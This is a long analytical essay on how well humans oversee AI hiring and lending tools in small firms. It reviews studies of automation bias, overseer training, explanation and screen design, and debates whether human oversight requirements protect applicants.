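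Fluent advice could plausibly strengthen several of the older mechanisms. A well-written summary of a CV may look like a completed check, so the office manager feels less need to open the file. A longer summary also gives her more chances to find something that matches her first impression. Fluent advice also makes agreeing easier, because she can copy the model's reasons into her records but has to write her own for an override. These are inferences, and the last would matter most where an employer asks for written justifications.

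### What changes in a small firm

No study seems to have compared these mechanisms in small and large firms, so any answer has to rest on inference. Staff in small firms could check the AI's advice either less or more than staff in large ones. An office manager who answers the phone and handles deliveries while reading applications has to divide her attention, as Skitka's students did with their joysticks. But she rarely uses the tool, so she has less opportunity to become complacent after seeing it be right many times.

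Selective adherence is probably a greater danger. She knows the workplace well, so she will have more opinions about who would fit in, and some of them will be useful. But in a firm of 20, her colleagues may share her assumptions, and nobody compares her choices with those of other recruiters.

The same knowledge should make her better than a distant HR department at recognising case-level errors, though not pattern-level ones.

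In a small firm, the incentives of an employee who oversees a hiring tool depend heavily on the owner. Her personal stake in the hire gives her a reason to check carefully, and the firm may not require a form for every override. But the owner, who pays for the tool, may take her disagreement with it as criticism of the purchase. Missing feedback is probably a bigger problem than in a large firm, because she makes so few hires.

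Working alone may matter less than it appears. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the flight task and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. The second person in each pair also had to finish a set of multiplication problems, much as a colleague in a small firm would have other work to do.

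## Does training make overseers better?

Training is the easiest remedy for a firm of 20 to arrange, and both the AI Act and Colorado's statute call for overseers to have some. Training can mean a general course on how AI works, a warning not to trust AI too much, practice with a tool that fails, or feedback on one's own decisions. Researchers have tested all four, but they have more often measured how much people check or how capable they feel than whether they override the recommendations they should.

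### General AI literacy

The people with the most training were doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

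The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but part of it may arise simply because the doctors with error-free advice had correct help on three cases where the others had none. Every participant took the course first, as *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, specifies, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done. The course may well have helped, but people with relevant expertise and 20 hours of training were still vulnerable to bad advice, and few small firms will give an office manager that much training.

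An experiment with students is more encouraging. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had received an AI-literacy lesson were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to accept a suggested prompt for a science task. Both groups judged the AI's answers more accurately when the prompt was clear, and the difference was larger for the trained students. This suggests that the lesson improved their judgement and did not just make them more doubtful. However, the students could read the content of the answers they were checking, which is easier than checking a score of 83.

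Short lessons seem to work best when they cover a specific weakness. In 2021, Chiang and Yin ran a brief session explaining that a machine-learning model may perform worse on some kinds of data. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the session reduced people's over-reliance on the model for cases unlike those it had learned from. The heating company's office manager could use that lesson if she knew that her tool had learned from call-centre applicants. A demonstration might make the point faster. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an introduction for lay users explaining that rotating or blurring a photograph of a skin lesion can change an AI's prediction, even though the lesion is the same. The office manager could similarly give her tool the same CV in two layouts.

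### Warnings about automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training and instructions may still reduce it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes an older flight-simulation study in which people who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it.

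Kupfer and colleagues then tested a warning about AI errors in a hiring task. Their 93 participants were nearly all students, and only ten had any HR experience. Using a dashboard with AI ratings, they picked five of ten applicants for each of two posts, with at most ten minutes per post. For each post, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". One group read a few extra sentences saying that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information.

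The warning led people to open more detailed pages about applicants, an average of 15 for the first post compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But their choices were no better. They picked 4.4 suitable applicants out of five for each post, while the basic group picked 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The warned group still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7 in the basic group.

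This is the clearest case of training that raised confidence without raising accuracy, though the task was so easy that participants had little room to improve. Those who opened more pages tended to choose better. Checking may have helped them, or conscientious people may simply do both. The score also can't show whether overrides changed. There were five suitable applicants for five places, so every unsuitable choice displaced a suitable one, and any extra correct and mistaken overrides would have cancelled out.

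Another group was told that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it, but this made no significant difference to their checking or their choices.

A warning may do more to stop people from absorbing a tool's bias than to help them spot the wrong recommendation among 60. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reported the first benefit in its experiments.

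Detailed instructions on how to check an AI's answers can even make people less accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, some participants received AI-generated research guidelines to help them judge a language model's answers to specialist questions. In the first wave, they did worse than participants without the guidelines on all three main measures of accuracy. The researchers suggest that the guidelines divided people's attention or were not very good. A checklist that a small firm downloads could have either problem.

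### Practice with a tool that fails

Seeing a tool fail has a stronger effect than being told that it might, but the lesson is narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. Half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults during an hour of practice, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

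In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid failed to announce two faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for a third.

| Failure in the test | Had only heard about failures | Had practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First unannounced fault: overlooked it | 80% | 18% |
| Second unannounced fault: overlooked it | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis: followed it | about 74% | about 74% |

The first row shows a very large difference, although 18% is only two people. The difference had almost vanished by the second missed fault, apparently because the other group had learned the same lesson from one real failure. An office manager can't count on learning that way. People eventually notice a spacecraft fault, but the manager would never find out that an applicant ranked 40th was good.

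The last row, which matters more for a small firm's training, shows that practice with missed faults did not improve how the students handled wrong advice. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse: trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed. So an overseer who has practised on applicants the tool ranked too high may not get better at looking for those it ranked too low.

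More thorough checking doesn't always lead to a correct override either. Among the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20% had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) suggests that people who make errors like these may notice the contradictory information and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in.

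Nobody tested whether the benefit lasted. Bahner and colleagues ran the practice and the test in one session, and Kupfer and colleagues gave their warning minutes before the task. The office manager might not fill her next vacancy until eight months after taking a course.

### Feedback on one's own decisions

Green and Chen found that immediately telling people each outcome made their risk estimates worse. A tutorial that also explains people's mistakes might work better. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 online participants answered two sets of six logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Between the sets, half of them completed a four-question tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

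The researchers concentrated on the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their own score on the first set. After the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. But there was no significant overall change in how well they used the AI's advice.

The averages combine two groups whose scores moved in opposite directions. People who had overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51% correct, which could easily be chance, and became somewhat better at handling disagreements with the AI. People who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The tutorial may have encouraged one group and misled the other, but luck is a simpler explanation. People who do unexpectedly well on six questions are likely to underestimate their score and to do worse on the next six. The same effect could explain some of the improvement in self-assessment, because the analysis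 left out everyone who had guessed their score correctly the first time.

Other evidence suggests that people can learn about themselves or the AI without getting better at the task or changing how they act. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people practised with an AI to identify images of blast cells, which are immature blood cells. One group's calibration improved: their stated probabilities came closer to how often they were right. But they became little or no better at telling the cells apart. An overseer with the same result would know better when she is unsure but catch few, if any, more errors. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) finds that feedback can change what people report believing about an AI without changing how much they rely on it. An office manager might say that she trusts the ranking less after the problem with the Portuguese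 job title, but still invite the top six.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments and found that, when people had limited feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. An office manager who judges a tool this way would be inclined to trust one that shares their blind spots.

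### Why an hour's course is a weak test of competence

Together, these results make it hard to treat a certificate from a one-hour course as evidence that someone can oversee a hiring tool. The certificate shows that she attended, and perhaps that she passed a quiz on what machine learning is. Her errors at work would have other causes, such as not opening a file or relying too much on a good feeling about an applicant.

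Trainees' own reports of how much they learned are weak evidence that they have become better overseers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people who had done a role-playing exercise rated their AI literacy about 7% higher on the combined scale than 133 people who hadn't. But such ratings can rise without any change in performance, as they did in the hiring experiment.

Counting an overseer's overrides before and after a training course would be a poor way to tell whether her judgment had improved. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode 30.5% of an AI's recommendations, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

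A short course can still be worth taking. An hour on the specific tool, covering which information it uses, which it leaves out and where it has gone wrong before, would give an overseer some problems to look for, but it wouldn't show whether they actually find them.

### A test with planted errors

A better test would be to give her files like the ones she handles at work, some with planted errors, and record what she does. For the heating company, this could mean 40 applications from past vacancies, without names or contact details, each with the tool's score and a recommendation to interview or reject. The recommendation would be sound in 30 of them, and in the other ten the owner would have changed the score or the recommendation so that it is clearly wrong.

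The planted errors should include scores that are too high and scores that are too low, because practice with one kind of failure may not carry over to another. For example, one applicant could score high despite lacking the driving licence that the job requires, and another could score low for a "short time in last role" that was a fixed-term contract. Before the test, someone who knows the job has to write down the right answer for every file and remove files without a clear answer. The office manager shouldn't know how many errors there are.

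Her answers give estimates of *h*, the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and *f*, the share of right ones that she overrides. A single mark out of 40 could be badly misleading, as four imaginary overseers show.

| Overseer | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound recommendations rejected, of 30 | Right decisions, of 40 | Errors per 1,000 at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
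| Careful | 7 | 1 | 36 | 60 |
| Slightly too quick to object | 7 | 3 | 34 | 120 |
| Suspicious of everything | 9 | 12 | 27 | 370 |

*The last column assumes that the tool is wrong 10% of the time and that people behave at work as they did in the test.*

The overseer who is slightly too quick to object scores four marks higher on the test than the one who accepts everything, but she would leave the firm with more errors. A quarter of the test files contain an error, compared with a tenth of the real ones, so mistaken overrides matter much more at work than in the test. The firm therefore has to take how often she catches errors and how often she overrides correct decisions, and apply both to a realistic error rate. If the provider can't supply one, the owner could try 5%, 10% and 20% and see whether the answer changes.

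A test of forty files is enough to identify someone who approves everything or objects to everything, but too small to certify anyone. With this tool, an overseer who catches 70% of errors is worth having only if she wrongly rejects fewer than about 8% of sound recommendations. Even if she rejected none of the 30 sound recommendations in the test, her true rate of wrong rejections could plausibly be as high as 10%. She will also be more alert during the test than on an ordinary working day, so the result is closer to her best performance than to her usual one.

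The test can also serve as practice if the owner goes through the missed errors with her afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues similarly suggest building deliberate errors into the system and pointing them out when people overlook them. Old or invented files are safer for this, because an overlooked error in a real vacancy could lose an applicant an interview.

### What the test would cost a firm of 20

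Most of the staff time goes into preparation. Choosing a file, removing personal details, agreeing on the right answer and sometimes planting an error might take 15 minutes, or ten hours for 40 files. The office manager would need three hours and 20 minutes to review them at her usual five minutes a file, although participants in the hiring experiment had only about a minute per applicant. If she and the owner then spend an hour discussing the results, the total is a little over 15 hours of staff time. At an assumed £25 to £40 an hour, including employer's costs, that is roughly £380 to £610. A test with 20 files and five errors would cost about half as much but be less informative.

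Repeating the test requires new files, because the office manager will remember the old ones. In a firm this small, she may also remember applicants from past vacancies, so the owner might have to invent some even for the first test. A general chatbot could draft fictional CVs quickly, but someone other than the office manager would still have to decide the correct answers, and the owner may not know enough about the job to do that well.

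The cost is modest, but the time required is large compared with the time the tool was meant to save. Reading all 60 applications for a vacancy takes five hours, and one full test takes as long as reading every application for three vacancies. For a loan clerk who checks hundreds of recommendations a year, the test would soon be worth the time. A firm that fills one post a year might do better to have the office manager read the applications.

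## Does the design of the screen and the workflow help?

A provider can improve a screen once for all its customers, while every firm has to train its own overseers. Designers have tried explaining recommendations, making people think about a case before they see the recommendation, showing the model's confidence score, and changing which cases come first. Most of these changes affect how often people agree with the AI, but far fewer help people tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

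### People with AI against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and people using the AI. The analysis reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

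| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| – where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| – where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. The last two rows explain much of the variation. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time for two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task also know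 better when to trust their own answer.

On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. But the results varied widely, and the average combines good and bad designs used by doctors, students and online workers. This gives reason to doubt that a standard explanation will fix weak oversight, though a particular design might still work. The experiments also predate most of the language-model tools now on sale.

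### Why explanations persuade

An explanation should help an overseer notice faulty reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using AIs that were about as accurate as the participants. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer.

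People judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining the answer reached 88%. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

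If an AI labels a mixed review "positive" and highlights only the cheerful sentences, the highlights support that label even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Language models can write explanations that are more persuasive than a few highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people's incomes were above a threshold. All of them saw predictions from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a paragraph of reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The paragraphs made people follow both right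 and wrong predictions more often, without a significant change in accuracy. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but there is no obvious reason why more fluent paragraphs from newer models would solve this problem.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people rightly accepted or rejected advice more often when they were given explanations, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations didn't measurably help them distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. If most advice is right, accepting more of it is enough to produce such a gain.

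### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people ignore explanations when checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. Online participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

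In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. Checking a coloured line for errors is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. Writing the path as "left, up, right" did not help in the same way, because people had to work through the directions themselves. When the screen turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people used that version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also led them to accept fewer wrong answers.

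The words "strong customer-facing experience" on the office manager's screen are more like the written directions, because she has to open the CV to check them. Even if they are true, she can't tell whether they justify a score of 84. An explanation that is easier to check would show the line of the CV behind each judgement and mark anything the software couldn't interpret. If "no customer experience found" appeared beside the Portuguese job title, she would see the mistake in seconds.

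This works only for errors the reviewer can see. Errors in the mazes were always visible, but a reviewer can't see a four-point deduction for a career break unless the provider chooses to display it. Displaying it may not be enough either, because the grades shown beside each characteristic in the Joint Research Centre's experiment seem to have passed the model's bias on to participants.

### Do explanations need feedback?

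A newer analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, is more hopeful. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis for whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. When participants had explanations without feedback, they did worse with AI than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

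The idea is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But the evidence comes from comparing studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. In both the review and GPT-4o experiments above, participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't raise their accuracy. Feedback may therefore be necessary but not sufficient. The office manager gets so little feedback that the discouraging estimate is more relevant to her.

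### Making people think before they see the advice

A forcing function is a step that interrupts quick agreement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. One screen showed the AI's suggestion only after the worker had answered, another showed it after 30 seconds, and the third showed it only on request. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

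| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

*Results from Buçinca and colleagues for identifying the ingredient. Both groups with AI also saw explanations.*

The three forcing steps worked about equally well. They considerably reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so lower accuracy on questions the AI got right must have offset most of the gain. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

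That loss matters more with a better tool. With an AI that was wrong 25% of the time, the forcing step made no net difference to accuracy. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 63% with the forcing step and 66% with advice shown at once.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A provider that relies on customer satisfaction surveys might therefore remove the step that protects applicants. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends judging these designs by whether people recover from the AI's errors, as well as by how confident or trusting they feel.

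Experts react to deciding first in much the same way. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessments from the start, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who decided first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds after seeing its assessments. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its assessments from the start were slightly more accurate, but they would have gained more if they hadn't also copied its mistakes.

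Deciding first didn't take the radiologists longer, but they had to examine every X-ray anyway. An office manager who normally opens 15 of 60 files would have to open many more.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues report that their earlier study found no difference between the two orders, and that Green and Chen found only marginal gains in overall accuracy from making people predict first. Deciding first seems mainly to give people's own judgement more weight. That is undesirable when the tool is a validated test like the one in the 15-firm hiring study, but easier to defend when it is an untested general-purpose score.

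### Showing how sure the model is

A confidence score can help an overseer choose which recommendations to review. The fairly skilled overseer from the earlier calculations, who catches 40% of wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of right ones, raised the number of errors from 100 to 105 by reviewing all 1,000 of the tool's recommendations. Suppose the tool marks 200 of them as uncertain, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. With the same skill, if she reviews only those 200, a fifth of the original number, she makes 24 correct overrides and 7 mistaken ones, which leaves 83 errors.

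The calculation assumes that the confidence scores are accurate and that she judges uncertain cases as well as easy ones, which is doubtful. Bansal and colleagues found that their review model's raw confidence scores were unreliable and had to correct them before using them. Even good confidence scores would steer her away from mistakes that get high scores, which could well include a systematic deduction for career breaks.

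People don't necessarily use information about the AI's confidence well. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only an explanation. But Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with a prediction alone. The beer reviewers who saw the AI's confidence scored highly, but we can't tell whether seeing it helped, because nobody in that experiment saw the AI's answers without it.

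Lee and colleagues studied uncertainty in a college admissions experiment, but they didn't test displaying it. Officers saw a score from one of two models, with no sign that the other might disagree. Showing them the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by only an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be random variation. The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have relied on it but treated small differences as unimportant. The experiment can't show which, and Lee and colleagues warn that people without the officers' expertise or discretion might react very differently.

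For a small firm, the difference between the models' scores may be the more useful result. The models differed only in whether their training data included an extra year of applicants, yet they scored the same person an average of 1.5 points apart. If the heating company's tool were equally unstable, retraining it could move a typical applicant about nine places in a list of 60. The office manager's cut-off falls between an applicant who scored 84 and one who scored 83. A screen that put both in a band marked "too close to separate" would be more accurate than one that ranked them by score.

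### Which cases come first

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students and researchers with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading everything, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. They then designed screens they would rather use.

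All four groups wanted to sort or filter the answers so they could concentrate on some of them. They suggested starting with the marks the AI was least sure about, students just below the pass mark, and answers with zero or full marks. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each result because they thought these would lead people back to regrading. Faas and colleagues turned the discussions into 12 points for designers to consider, including whether overseers understand their role and can see what their interventions change. The workshops recorded what people wanted but did not test whether the new screens helped them catch more errors.

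Their approach only partly suits a hiring tool. The applicants ranked seventh to twelfth are comparable to students just below the pass mark, and reading their files is a good use of half an hour. But a reviewer who reads only the files near the cut-off will miss an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 40th. This also leaves the other rejections unread, which is when Colorado's presumption is hardest to rebut.

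A ranked list is both a recommendation and a reading order. The office manager reads the first files when she is fresh and may stop once she has six good candidates. If the same applicants appeared in random order with the scores hidden, the AI's ranking would no longer decide whom she reads first. The Jobindex recruiters found a more balanced group of candidates when they searched beyond the AI's list than when they chose from it. This suggests that a list can narrow the choice, but it doesn't show that hiding the ranking would lead to better hires.

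Asking staff for reasons raises a similar problem of timing. Even if a firm requires reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for overriding it, staff who can already see the score can justify agreeing by repeating the tool's explanation. If they write a line before the score appears, they have to base it on the file.

### What a firm can do with a screen it cannot change

The heating company can't redesign its hiring tool, but it can imitate some of these designs through its own procedure.

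| Design | What only the provider can build | What the firm can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable explanations | Links from each judgement to the line of the CV behind it | Open the CV and look for the stated reason |
| Deciding first | A setting that hides scores until the reviewer enters a view | Read downloaded applications before opening the tool |
| Uncertainty | Tested confidence scores, or bands for applicants too close to separate | Treat small gaps in score as ties |
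| Order | Random order, or uncertain cases first | Shuffle the files and read some from the lower half |
| Reasons | A required note for every decision | Write one line per file before looking at the score |

A small firm can use the middle column as a list of questions to ask before subscribing. Someone with no technical knowledge can ask whether the screen can hide the scores and then watch the provider demonstrate it. These requests are reasonable even from a small customer, because the AI Act requires providers to design their systems for effective oversight. Providers may also be more willing to add these features than to make a change for one firm, since every customer could use them.

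Reading the applications before seeing the scores needs no cooperation from the provider, as long as someone can download them without the scores. If the office manager reads all 60 first, it takes five hours and the tool becomes a second opinion. In a quicker version, a colleague picks 12 files at random and the office manager spends an hour reading them, writing "interview", "maybe" or "reject" on each, with a reason. She then opens the ranking and reads the top 15. She will probably have read about three of those already, so the whole exercise takes around two hours, compared with an hour and a quarter for the top 15 alone.

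If the tool has put three suitable applicants far down the list, there is about a 49% chance that the sample of 12 includes at least one of them. Finding none therefore wouldn't show that the ranking is sound, but finding even one would be a good reason for her to read the rest.

How she responds to the scores matters as much as reading the CV first, because the radiologists' experience suggests that she will tend to stick to her first view. Where she and the tool disagree, she could reopen the file and look for a specific fact that one of them missed, such as a required licence or a job title in another language. She would then change her mind if she had missed something, or override the tool if it had. If she finds nothing, she will learn more from an interview or a phone call than from rereading the CV. Her dated notes would also be useful evidence in Colorado that she had reviewed more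 than the score.

An office manager who uses a general chatbot has more control over the design, because her request determines what appears on the screen. She could ask it to list each applicant's licences, relevant jobs and dates, with the exact words from the CV beside each item, instead of asking it for the best six applicants. She would then do the ranking herself and could check each quotation in seconds, though she would still have to look for anything the chatbot left out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing work this way, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments they analysed had tried this, and the average gain (*g* = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

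## Can someone who cannot evaluate the model be a competent overseer?

A better screen may help the office manager read an application, but she still won't know how the tool turns it into a score of 83. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Sceptics think oversight rules require people to do something they can't, and so make weak systems look safe. Defenders think a person who knows the case and has the power to act can prevent harm without understanding the model.

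### The case against relying on an overseer

The fullest statement of the sceptical case is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight achieves what it is for. One part of the argument concerns ability:

1. An overseer protects people from a tool's errors only if she can tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones.
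2. Most evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, and training and explanations haven't solved the problem.
3. So a rule that relies on an overseer doesn't reliably protect people.

The other part concerns what such a rule does to everyone else:

1. The promise of an overseer makes organisations and the public readier to accept a tool they wouldn't trust on its own.
2. The overseer doesn't catch the tool's flaws.
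3. When harm follows, managers and providers can blame her.
4. So the rule can leave people less protected than if there had been no rule and more scrutiny of the tool.

The claim about ability is too broad. It fits people who only recheck a model's inputs much better than it fits people who have their own information, such as the Allegheny screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception, or the staff in the later Colorado trial.

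Green also argues that organisations adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. Checking often is harder, but an overseer can catch some errors without predicting better than the model. A loan clerk may be worse than the model at predicting default and still notice that someone entered a customer's yearly income as a monthly figure.

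The argument about blame rests on cases such as one in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have been more careful, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use. Madeleine Elish, quoted in the EDPS's TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calls people in the detective's position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but these people protect the technology by taking the blame.

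Distrusting a system does not protect against accidents either. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe in *Humans in the Loop* how the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's captain had found the new navigation system unreliable and used it in manual mode, not knowing that this switched off several safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

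These are selected disasters, so they can't show how often overseers take the blame for a bad system. But the argument doesn't depend on oversight failing every time. Green points out that even effective oversight could make an unjust tool harder to criticise. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies failures of human oversight, finds that the causes are often outside the overseer's control and warns against scapegoating. In a firm of 20, the owner who chose the tool may also decide whether the office manager was at fault.

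Green would require a government agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it, but doesn't conclude that governments should simply remove the human. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, goes further and calls for randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems. It argues that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The adopted act doesn't require such trials, and a heating company couldn't run one. But the company can still refuse to buy a tool if it would have to rely on its office manager to make up for the tool's flaws.

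Crootof and colleagues are only partly sceptics, because they take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. They criticise lawmakers who fall into what they call the MABA-MABA trap, which is to assume that adding a person will supply whatever the machine lacks. The name comes from the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work. A combined system can just as easily have both human bias and a machine's inflexibility.

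They also point out that lawmakers may want a person involved for reasons other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, slowing it down or preserving someone's dignity. A rejected applicant who phones the heating company can speak to somebody who has read his application, which has some value even if her overrides don't improve the shortlist. But if the firm wants her there for that reason, it shouldn't tell applicants that she protects them from the tool's mistakes.

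### The case for an overseer who knows the case

A defender can accept most of Green's evidence and still argue as follows:

1. The purpose of oversight is to reduce the risk of harm.
2. Some harmful errors are visible in a single case to anyone who knows the facts.
3. Noticing such an error takes knowledge of the case, and preventing the harm takes power to act. Neither takes knowledge of how the model works.
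4. So someone who can't evaluate the model can be a competent overseer for errors of that kind.

The first premise comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which warns against dismissing oversight before anyone has settled what would make it effective. The third premise needs a small correction, because the office manager does need some knowledge about the model. She has to know what information the tool uses and what the tool is for, or she can't tell that a fact is missing or that an applicant falls outside its purpose. A page of clear instructions could provide this knowledge.

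The conclusion covers only the errors she can see, and nobody seems to have measured what share of a hiring or lending tool's errors those are.

### Which errors can she see?

| Error | Hiring example | Lending example | Visible in one file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The tool misreads a two-column CV and attaches the wrong dates to each job | Someone types a yearly income into the box for monthly income | Yes |
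| Missing fact | An applicant did the same job through an agency, but the CV names only the agency | A missed payment was for a bill that the supplier later cancelled | Yes, if she asks |
| Case outside the intended use | A tool for experienced staff scores a school leaver | A score for personal loans rates a café's business loan | Yes, if she knows the intended use |
| Absurd result | The same CV scores 88 on Monday and 61 on Tuesday | A customer's income rises, nothing else changes, and the tool recommends a lower limit | Yes, if she sees both results |
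| Miscalibration | Only 60% of applicants with an "80% chance" of staying a year do so | 9% of borrowers with a "5% risk" of default do so | No |
| Group bias | Applicants with foreign accents score lower for equally good interviews | The tool refuses reliable customers from one district more often than equally reliable ones elsewhere | No |
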